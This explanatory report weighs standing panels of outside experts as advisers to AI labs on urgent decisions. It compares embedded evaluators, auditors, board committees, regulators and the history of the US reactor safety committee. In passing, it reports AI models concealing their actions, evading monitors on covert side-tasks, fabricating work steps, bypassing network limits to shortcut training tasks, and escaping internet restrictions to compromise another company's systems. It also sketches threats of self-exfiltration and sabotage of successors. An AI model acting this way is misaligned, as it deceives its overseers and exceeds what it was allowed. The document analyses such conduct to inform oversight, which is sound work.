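# Standing Panels of Outside Experts as Advisers on Urgent AI Development Decisions

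## What is a standing expert panel, and which AI decisions would it advise on?

A standing expert panel is a group of outside experts whom an organisation appoints before it needs them and can convene at short notice. Governments have used such panels for decades to advise on nuclear reactors, new medicines and defence research. Under the proposal for artificial intelligence (AI), a lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, should choose, vet and brief a panel in advance, then consult it when the lab faces a dangerous decision with little time. The panel would advise the lab, which in the simplest arrangement would still make the decision.

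Such a panel would matter most in a critical window, a period of days to a few months in which a lab must make hard-to-reverse decisions about powerful AI. For example, a lab cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) once someone has copied them, and it cannot easily undo the work of a model that has spent weeks writing the lab's code.

Suppose a lab has just trained a model that is much better at AI research than its predecessor, and wants to set thousands of copies to work on the next model. Some tests suggest that the new model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a handful of transcripts it conceals what it has done, and the engineers disagree about whether this is corner-cutting or something more deliberate. A competitor is close behind. Management has given itself a week to decide whether to go ahead,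 and only employees have read the evidence.

Anthropic faced a milder form of this choice with its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card, the safety report that a lab publishes alongside a model. Because training had brought a large jump in capability, the company blocked the first usable version for 24 hours from agentic work, in which a model acts on its own, for example by editing and running code. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included replaying a week of real internal coding requests and testing whether the model would steal its own weights, which it refused to do. But it was better than its predecessor at finishing covert side-tasks without a monitor flagging them, and it sometimes fabricated steps in its work. The staff found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and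 recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and the company lifted the block.

The check missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later during monitored internal use. Anthropic said that the worst behaviours are rare and that its automated auditor struggled to imitate the very long sessions that most worried the company. The testing group was also too small to supply the variety of everyday use, and the one-day limit drew attention towards blatant failures. An outside panel reading the same results that day would probably have agreed with the staff, since the evidence that mattered did not yet exist. But advisers with no stake in the model could still have asked how much a day of short tests can reveal about long sessions, and pressed for tighter permissions in the first weeks of use.

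### Decisions that a panel might review

Both of these cases involve a decision about internal use, which is probably the best kind of decision to bring to a panel. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company, often long before release. A misaligned model might start running copies of itself outside the lab's control, or tamper with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model just before release comes too late to prevent either. Outsiders can also easily miss the decision, since no customer sees the model.

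A lab may have to decide even earlier whether to continue a training run. When Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview, it found that the model had occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. The model attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. One expert might see a flaw in the training environment that engineers should patch, while another might want to stop the run and find out what else the model has learned from being rewarded for this behavior. Stopping leaves expensive chips idle, so there is considerable pressure to patch the environment and continue.

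Release is the most familiar of these decisions and already involves the most outside testing, so a panel would probably add less there. It could still help with the terms of a release, such as whether to begin with a small group of users, or whether to keep the weights private and offer access only through the lab's servers.

The last decision is whether to resume after an incident. In 2026 OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had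 to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Such an investigation can establish part of what happened, but someone must still decide whether to switch the model back on, and with which restrictions. A company is badly placed to make that decision alone because it loses work every day the model stays off.

### How a panel differs from other forms of oversight

Labs already deal with several other kinds of overseer. The table compares them with a standing panel by who appoints them, what they see, who receives their findings and how binding those findings are.

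| | Who appoints it | What it sees | Whom it tells | What force its words have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | The lab, in advance, perhaps through a separate selection committee | The evidence that bears on one decision | The executives or directors who must decide; perhaps the public later | Advice, unless the lab has agreed by contract to follow it |
| External auditor | The lab, sometimes because a law requires it | Records that show whether the lab has met a stated standard | The lab, and sometimes a regulator or the public | A finding that the lab did or did not comply |
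| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation, by agreement with the lab | Internal systems, staff and documents, with some of an employee's access | The lab's safety leadership and, where the terms allow, its directors and the public | Findings and recommendations |
| Board committee | The company's directors, from among themselves | What management supplies and what the directors demand | The full board | As much authority over management as the board has given it |
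| Regulator | A government, under a statute | What the law entitles it to demand | The government, the courts and the public | Orders, penalties or refusal of permission, where the law provides for them |

An auditor needs a standard to check a company against. Illinois, for example, now requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have voluntarily agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But a lab can follow every written procedure and still not know what to do about a model that may be misaligned. Deciding that requires judgement and is outside an auditor's job.

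Embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab, come closer to a standing panel. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining models during training, testing and internal use. These evaluators produce evidence, while a panel would weigh others' evidence and advise the lab on what to do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on actual decisions. A panel with a fixed role in those decisions would complement the evaluators well, because it would consider their findings when advising the lab.

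Unlike a panel, a board committee has authority over the company. But its members are also directors of that company, and many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. A regulator is more independent of the lab than any body the lab chooses itself could be, but it can act only within its legal powers, which may not cover a model the lab uses only internally.

### Where the question comes from

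The idea of a standing expert panel combines thinking about how to run a dangerous project with thinking about company governance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In November 2017 he answered a researcher who had asked him to describe a good project for building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* lists six requirements: trustworthy command, closed research, strong operational security, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset", and enough resources to stay well ahead of less cautious rivals. It describes token, improving and adequate performance for each requirement, and also excellent performance for command, security and resources. He posted the document on the forum LessWrong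 in May 2022.

None of Yudkowsky's six demands is for an advisory panel, but those for secrecy and trustworthy command bear directly on one and have conflicting implications for it. To meet his demand for secrecy, a project must share information only with those who need it and screen every member as if for a government security clearance. Yudkowsky adds that if a well-screened project merges with a poorly screened one, the merged project will include unscreened people. By the same reasoning, a lab that shares its secrets with outside advisers is only as secure as the least careful of them.

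He asks that everyone in authority, up to the governing board, understand how hard and dangerous alignment is. He also expects whoever operates the first AGI to hold a single effective veto over all later uses of superhuman AI. If so few people may hold that much power, others have good reason to want a check on it, and the leaders of a wholly closed project cannot show them that they deserve trust. One compromise is a small panel whose members the lab has screened in advance. This adds only a few people to those who know about the work, and the lab has time to choose them carefully.

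In the same document, Yudkowsky raises an objection to this compromise: people with only ordinary caution may be unable to recognise deeper security thinking in others. If so, a lab without the right mindset would tend to pick advisers who also lack it, and the panel would endorse the lab's mistakes. The weight given to secrecy also depends on his forecast, which assumed a period of at least a year in which leaked code would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. Anyone who thinks a leak would be less dangerous can accept more outsiders.

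The second, more practical line of thought appears in *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, April 2023), which breaks the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. An ethics board can have a broader role than a standing panel, since it may also interpret a company's principles or act as a contact for whistleblowers, but most of the choices apply to both. A board that is a separate legal entity is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding, but it is slower to learn about the company. An internal board learns more, but management can disband it at will.

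Schuett and colleagues also drew on failures. Google closed its external advisory council one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the people it had appointed, which is a warning about choosing members. At Axon, a company that makes police equipment, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon's case is more relevant to a panel on call, because a lab that alone decides when to convene its advisers can also decide not to. Axon's board held two official meetings a year and Google's council planned four, which is too infrequent to help a lab that has a week to decide. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, could meet sooner because it required only two days' notice for a remote meeting and waived the notice in an imminent emergency.

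### The basic case for and against

The people inside a lab share an employer, a commercial position and months of work on the same model. Schuett and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can lead companies to cut corners on safety. They give the example of Google, which announced after OpenAI released ChatGPT that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Insiders can also miss things. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges this and credits outside assessors with independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view.

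Outsiders can also make a decision more credible if they are independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A panel working under similar conditions would be easier to believe than a lab vouching for its own model.

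These arguments support outside advice in general. A standing panel also lets the lab finish its preparation before a decision becomes urgent. Checking a candidate's background and ties, agreeing on confidentiality and explaining how the lab's systems work can easily take longer than the week in the opening example. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about embedded evaluators, who work faster after an incident if they already know the lab's systems and the lab has already settled their access.

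But consulting a panel also takes time. A lab with a week to decide can spare a day for its advisers, but one that has given itself 24 hours hardly can, and a rival may not wait. More people would also know the lab's secrets, and most of them would have other jobs to return to. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision, limits on what visitors may take away, and cooling-off periods before they work elsewhere. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it.

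Outside experts also know less about a lab's systems than its own staff do. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a lab's internal processes but cannot replace them, because internal teams understand their own systems deeply. The claim about who knows more is hard to dispute, even though the Forum's position suits the labs. The gap is wider when a panel depends on the lab for its information. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company may withhold or misrepresent information, on purpose or not, or bury the important page in a long document. They add that ethics boards mostly support or duplicate work that others in the company already do, though they think an extra layer of defence is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

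The most troubling objection is that a panel might make a lab less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they come to rely on a board's review, which is dangerous when the board can only do a quick sanity check. They believe clear expectations and the right incentives would reduce the problem. The Mythos Preview episode suggests how it could still arise. If a panel had approved internal use at the end of those 24 hours, respected experts would have endorsed a check that had missed the model's worst behaviour.

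## What outside advice and scrutiny do AI labs have now?

Apollo Research notes that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That changed in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing evaluators inside their companies and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. Some labs also answer to directors or trustees with authority over the company, and a few have set up councils of outside advisers. These arrangements all serve purposes other than giving quick advice on a dangerous decision, so none is a standing panel. But some could supply a panel with evidence, and others could act on its advice.

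### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The White House has since listed xAI as SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories should establish. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it reveals. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Above them all, an independent committee of the company's directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company addresses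 their findings.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

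The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a public timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the same date to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor months before any auditing begins.

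Under these terms the lab chooses its own auditor, who reviews the lab's controls and reports to its directors. That could be useful, but the auditor wouldn't advise the lab on what to do about a model that may be misaligned.

Outside checks also need someone with the power to act on them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, who warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She lists measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord partly addresses the last two by making a board committee responsible for repairs, but this is only a voluntary promise. The committee may be the most useful part of the accord for a standing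 panel, since it would give each signatory a group of directors who could receive the panel's advice and question management about it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work on those terms. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outsiders to see that material and share reasoned conclusions about the risks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

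METR already knew Anthropic fairly well. Over the previous year it had reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. In September, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

Two publications of 5 November show what deeper access can produce. One of them, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for judging when a critical window might open, because a lab whose models improve faster has less time to react to each one. METR could state its main conclusions freely, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Advisers who had to rely on the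 same evidence within a week would face the same difficulty and have less time to discuss it.

The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checks the company's judgement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Disagreements like this make outside advice worth having, because a threshold does little good if the company that set it is slow to notice that its models have crossed it.

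The review assessed the models that Anthropic had almost four months before the review came out. Anthropic didn't publish the report that METR was reviewing until August, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast METR's staff could work in an emergency. But it does mean that published reviews of this kind arrive too late for most decisions in a critical window. The reviewers now know Anthropic's systems, so they should be quicker next time.

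Anthropic's second evaluator, SecureBio, specialises in the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Epoch AI, a research group, lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the three public benchmarks that appear most often in labs' assessments of biological risk. These benchmarks are sets of questions that a computer can mark automatically. Epoch AI found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They make it easy to compare models, but a lab can't tell from a high score whether its safeguards are good enough for a release. A specialist who had seen both the score and the safeguards could at least offer a view on that.

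The third is Accenture, a large consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic pays for the evaluation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, and Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell services built on Claude.

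Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe its decisions about building and deploying models and to speak directly to employees. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Evaluators may therefore see a dangerous decision being made and report on it, but the company still makes the decision. The programme is still growing, and Anthropic is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had compromised.

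### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each will do.

In its four-month pilot Apollo Research is looking for subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to defeat the measures that keep it under control. It will assess four claims:

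1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Organising the evidence this way would help a panel, because each claim can fail separately and each failure calls for a different response. If training rewarded subversion, the lab may have to retrain the model. If only the fourth claim fails, the model may be harmless, but the lab can no longer rely on reading its reasoning to check. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on the remaining questions.

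METR's first assignment is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second assessment, in which METR would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

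Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest assignment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, that OpenAI is not paying for. The team will review the company's own alignment tests to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. Executives who must decide quickly usually have to rely on their staff's test results without checking them, so it would help them a great deal to know beforehand which tests miss problems.

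Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this seems a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but it's a weaker form of oversight than the other three assignments.

Critics have focused on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce itself says its terms are not comparable to such access. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, noting that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act and that it chose credible partners. Such work may not stay voluntary for long, and OpenAI apparently doesn't want it to. Rubio-Licht reports that the company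 supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require labs to embed outside evaluators.

The evaluators' short terms matter at least as much for urgent decisions. Transluce's six weeks end in January. It and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If a dangerous decision arises between those two projects, Transluce's staff may have no access and no agreed role. Apollo Research's four months will also end. A lab could solve this cheaply by keeping a few of the evaluators on call after their projects end, with their vetting and confidentiality agreements still in force.

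Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce may also take disagreements about access or redactions directly to that committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. A similar arrangement would suit a standing panel well, because its advisers would not have to depend on the managers whose plans they were criticising to pass their advice on.

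### Directors, trustees and internal councils

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, which no evaluator can do. heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* reports that OpenAI gave it this power in 2024, when the company turned an earlier safety committee into an oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its head. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and cybersecurity expert. OpenAI was to brief the committee regularly, and the members had reportedly reviewed the o1 model before its release.

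heise doubted that the committee could be independent when all its members were also directors of OpenAI, and compared it with Meta's Oversight Board, whose members hold no other position at Meta and whose decisions the company must follow. This is a fair criticism, but the committee's ties to the company also give it authority. It has two other limits that matter more here. A power over releases does not by itself cover the decision to use a model internally. And with only one AI researcher among the four original members, the committee would probably want expert help before it judged whether a few strange transcripts pointed to a misaligned model. A standing panel could provide that help and leave the decision to the directors.

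Anthropic has an additional body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors and, in time, a majority. The trustees are therefore more independent of the company's profits than most directors are. But their main power is to choose directors, which works over months or years. This could make the board more willing to listen to a panel, but it would do little to settle a decision about a particular model that had to be made within days.

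Google DeepMind has relied more on its own staff. In 2025 it described two internal groups. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the company's work, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures. Both have an advantage over outsiders because they can presumably meet quickly and see whatever they need, but their members work for the company whose plans they review. As a signatory of the accord, Google has now promised to add an external auditor and a review by an independent board committee.

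Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called in July 2026 for a US-led standards body for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed such a body, which would test advanced models before release. It could employ more specialists than any one lab's panel and would not depend on a single company to exist. But if it tested models only before release, it would miss earlier decisions about training and internal use.

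### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts, whom the European Commission selects for their knowledge of AI and their independence from the companies that develop it. The Commission planned for up to 60 members. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, on matters such as how to evaluate a model's abilities and which models pose systemic risks (risks serious enough to affect the whole Union).

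The panel can also act on its own initiative by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act. It may do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel cannot give orders to a lab, but after an alert the Commission may demand information, evaluate the model and require the company to reduce the risk.

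Of the bodies described so far, this one is closest to a standing panel, because its experts are in place before any particular danger appears. But they advise a regulator. A lab that is unsure about its own model cannot simply call them in, and they may not know there is anything to ask about. The Act is also mainly concerned with models that companies put on the European market, so a lab could easily spend a week arguing over an unreleased model without involving them. The alert would still be worth copying in a lab's panel, because advisers who can raise a concern unasked are harder to avoid than those who must wait for an invitation. Having to wait was the weakness of Axon's ethics board.

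### Two company councils

Labs have also appointed outside advisers, with mixed results. In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider the ethics of its work on AI and other technologies. Most of the controversy was over the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council in early April, before it had met.

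Google wanted a range of opinion on broad social questions, which made each appointment a political statement. A lab appointing a panel to advise on whether a model is misaligned can choose members more narrowly for technical skill, which may attract less anger. It won't avoid disputes entirely, because experts on AI risk also disagree in public and have opponents. The episode is a reason to appoint a panel early. Google's council had not started work when Google lost it, but a lab that had to replace its advisers during a critical window would probably have to decide without them.

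OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has given the company advice it did not want. OpenAI announced the council in October 2025, appointing eight specialists in subjects such as psychology and psychiatry to advise on how its products affect people's emotional health. The company said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. On the day OpenAI announced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults who had verified their age.

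The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had unanimously warned against this plan, and that OpenAI had postponed the launch but continued with the plan. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely, and that employees and investors had also been uneasy about it. The decision matched the council's advice, at least for a time. It is hard to tell how much the advice influenced it, because a company that takes advice voluntarily doesn't have to respond to it or explain why it changed its mind.

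## What does the US reactor safety committee show about giving a panel legal standing?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has less freedom in how it uses its outside experts than OpenAI has with its well-being council. The NRC may reject the advice of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but by law the committee must review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor, and its report must be made public. Congress imposed these duties in 1957, partly because the NRC's predecessor had kept quiet about the committee's doubts about a reactor near Detroit.

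### How the committee works

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme after the Second World War, set up its first reactor safety committee in June 1947. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it and compared it to a traffic cop, unpopular but necessary. In 1953 the AEC merged this group with a second committee, which advised on reactor sites, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS History*. When Congress replaced the AEC as regulator with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, the committee moved intact to the new agency.

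The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*, allows up to fifteen members. The NRC's commissioners appoint them for four-year terms, and the members choose their own chair. They work part-time, about 100 days a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*, a summary of a 2026 vacancy notice.

The committee is independent of the NRC's staff, who evaluate each application, and it reports directly to the commissioners, who head the agency and make the decision. The commissioners therefore get a second technical opinion that has not passed through the staff. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* states that most meetings are open and that any member of the public may ask to speak. The committee is less independent of the commissioners because they choose its members.

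*Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) describes how a review proceeds. The staff evaluate the application and send the committee their documents, in principle at least four weeks before a meeting. A subcommittee of three to six members with relevant expertise questions the staff and the applicant. The full committee, which met about ten times a year at the time, then discusses the subject again and agrees on a letter to the commissioners.

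These letters can be specific. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supported a large revision of the NRC's rules but warned that its breadth and speed might have introduced contradictions. It also said the guidance on calculating a worst-case radiation dose did not make clear whether to count accidents in which a reactor's power surges and the emergency shutdown fails. In some very small reactors, such accidents could be much worse than a loss of cooling. The committee was able to send this letter about two weeks after its July meeting because its members had already spent six months discussing the subject with the staff in closed sessions.

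### The Fermi reactor and the 1957 law

In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later known as Fermi 1, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fast breeders are designed to produce more nuclear fuel than they use, and this one was far more complex than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. Hossein Nourbakhsh, the committee's senior technical adviser, describes the case in *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Nuclear News, 2023), drawing on the work of two NRC historians.

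After reviewing the application and talking to the company, the committee sent the AEC an internal report. It concluded that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run without danger to the public, though it did not find the design unsafe. The committee also doubted that the company could resolve the safety questions in time for its planned operating licence, and it urged the AEC to expand its experiments on fast breeders. A lab's advisers could easily conclude that they, too, know too little to judge a model's safety when its strange behaviour has several possible explanations.

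The AEC had a legal duty to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed", but did not tell it about these reservations. The legislators learned of the safety concerns during hearings. They also learned that the AEC's chairman planned to attend the ground-breaking for a reactor that his agency was still evaluating. The AEC would give them the report only if they kept it confidential. It refused to give the state of Michigan a copy because it said it should not disclose internal documents.

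Even when a question was sent directly to the advisers, the AEC might answer it. Earlier that year Senator Bourke Hickenlooper had written to the committee about the public safety of reactors, and the AEC's Willard Libby had replied, assuring him that the licensing system showed a caution "unique in industrial history".

The AEC was more optimistic about the reactor than its advisers and granted the construction permit. It had some grounds, since the company had agreed to run tests on the committee's questions and a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. The AEC also inserted the word "conditional" to stress that the company would have to resolve the uncertainties before it could operate the plant. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. A half-built reactor still puts pressure on whoever must later approve it, and Justice William Douglas warned in dissent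 that once the company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. A lab that begins an expensive training run while promising to answer safety questions later would create the same pressure.

Fermi 1 partially melted down in October 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. The accident injured nobody. The meltdown is only weak evidence that the committee was right, because the 1956 report was about missing data and did not predict this fault.

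As Emche and colleagues point out, the AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In that respect it was more like an AI lab, which judges the safety of a model it also wants to use and sell, than like today's NRC. The AEC consulted its experts but then kept their answer from people who might have objected to the permit, and a lab with a purely private panel could do the same.

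Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The law made the committee a statutory body, which the AEC could no longer abolish at will, and required it to review every application for a power reactor. It also required the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on each reactor. The publication requirement addressed what the AEC had done in the Fermi case. The review requirement went further, because the AEC had not tried to avoid consulting the committee. It was the part of the law that people later wanted to change.

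### Three Mile Island and the burden of compulsory review

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, recommended keeping and strengthening the committee. It wanted the members to stay part-time so that they would remain independent, and to have more staff for their own analysis. It also recommended that the law no longer require the committee to review every application. When the committee chose to review one, the commission wanted it to be able to raise any safety issue in the licensing proceedings and require a formal response.

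The NRC took up the idea in its plan of action after the accident. The plan, summarised in the NRC's *Task V.C*, proposed to strengthen the committee by asking Congress to end the committee's "compulsory jurisdiction". The committee agreed in January 1980 that its role should be stronger.

Removing a panel's right to see every case can strengthen it, because members' time is limited. Ten people working 100 days a year have about 1,000 days between them. If most of those days go to plants similar to ones already reviewed, few are left for an unfamiliar design or a weakness that many plants share. A committee that must review every case also cannot signal particular concern about one by choosing to examine it.

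Congress left compulsory review of new reactors in place, but in April 1981 the NRC changed its own rules to let the committee take part in making safety regulations. According to Gayed (2026), in an investment newsletter titled *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, the committee could start studies of general safety problems under these rules, and the commissioners had to respond within 90 days when it recommended a new rule. The committee therefore gained some of the initiative that Kemeny's commission wanted for it, while keeping all of its compulsory work.

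### Are the reviews worth the delay?

Emche and colleagues interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members and former NRC commissioners, for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants advanced reactors built sooner. One complaint was that the committee gets involved near the end of the staff's review, when new questions cause the most delay. The staff often sent their documents late, and if a meeting was postponed, the next free date could be months away.

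The interviewees also described a good deal of duplication. Between seven and nine members attended each of seven subcommittee meetings between August and October 2022, and eight attended the full committee's October meeting, so much the same people could hear the same case twice. Some members asked questions out of personal curiosity. The staff rehearsed repeatedly so that they could answer anything, and the applicants paid for the staff's time.

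A more worrying complaint was that the staff often deferred to the committee instead of defending their own analysis. Some members held such strong views on their favourite subjects that the staff expected a fight over any new proposal. This is also a safety problem, because the commissioners no longer get two separate opinions if one group gives way to the other. A lab's engineers might defer in the same way to a famous outside expert who knows much less about their model.

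France and Germany both have standing groups of experts that advise on reactor safety, so the report's claim that every comparable foreign regulator manages without such a committee is overstated. The interviewees also did not want to abolish the American committee. They overwhelmingly thought it could be valuable, and several said it was at its best on new kinds of problem.

In the mid-1960s, as companies proposed much larger reactors, members of the US reactor safety committee worried that if emergency cooling failed, a melting core could break through the containment building. They pressed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to set up a task force on the problem, and General Electric and Westinghouse improved their cooling systems. According to Nourbakhsh, the task force's report and the committee's recommendations also helped persuade the AEC to commission a study of how likely severe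 accidents were, which began the use of probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants.

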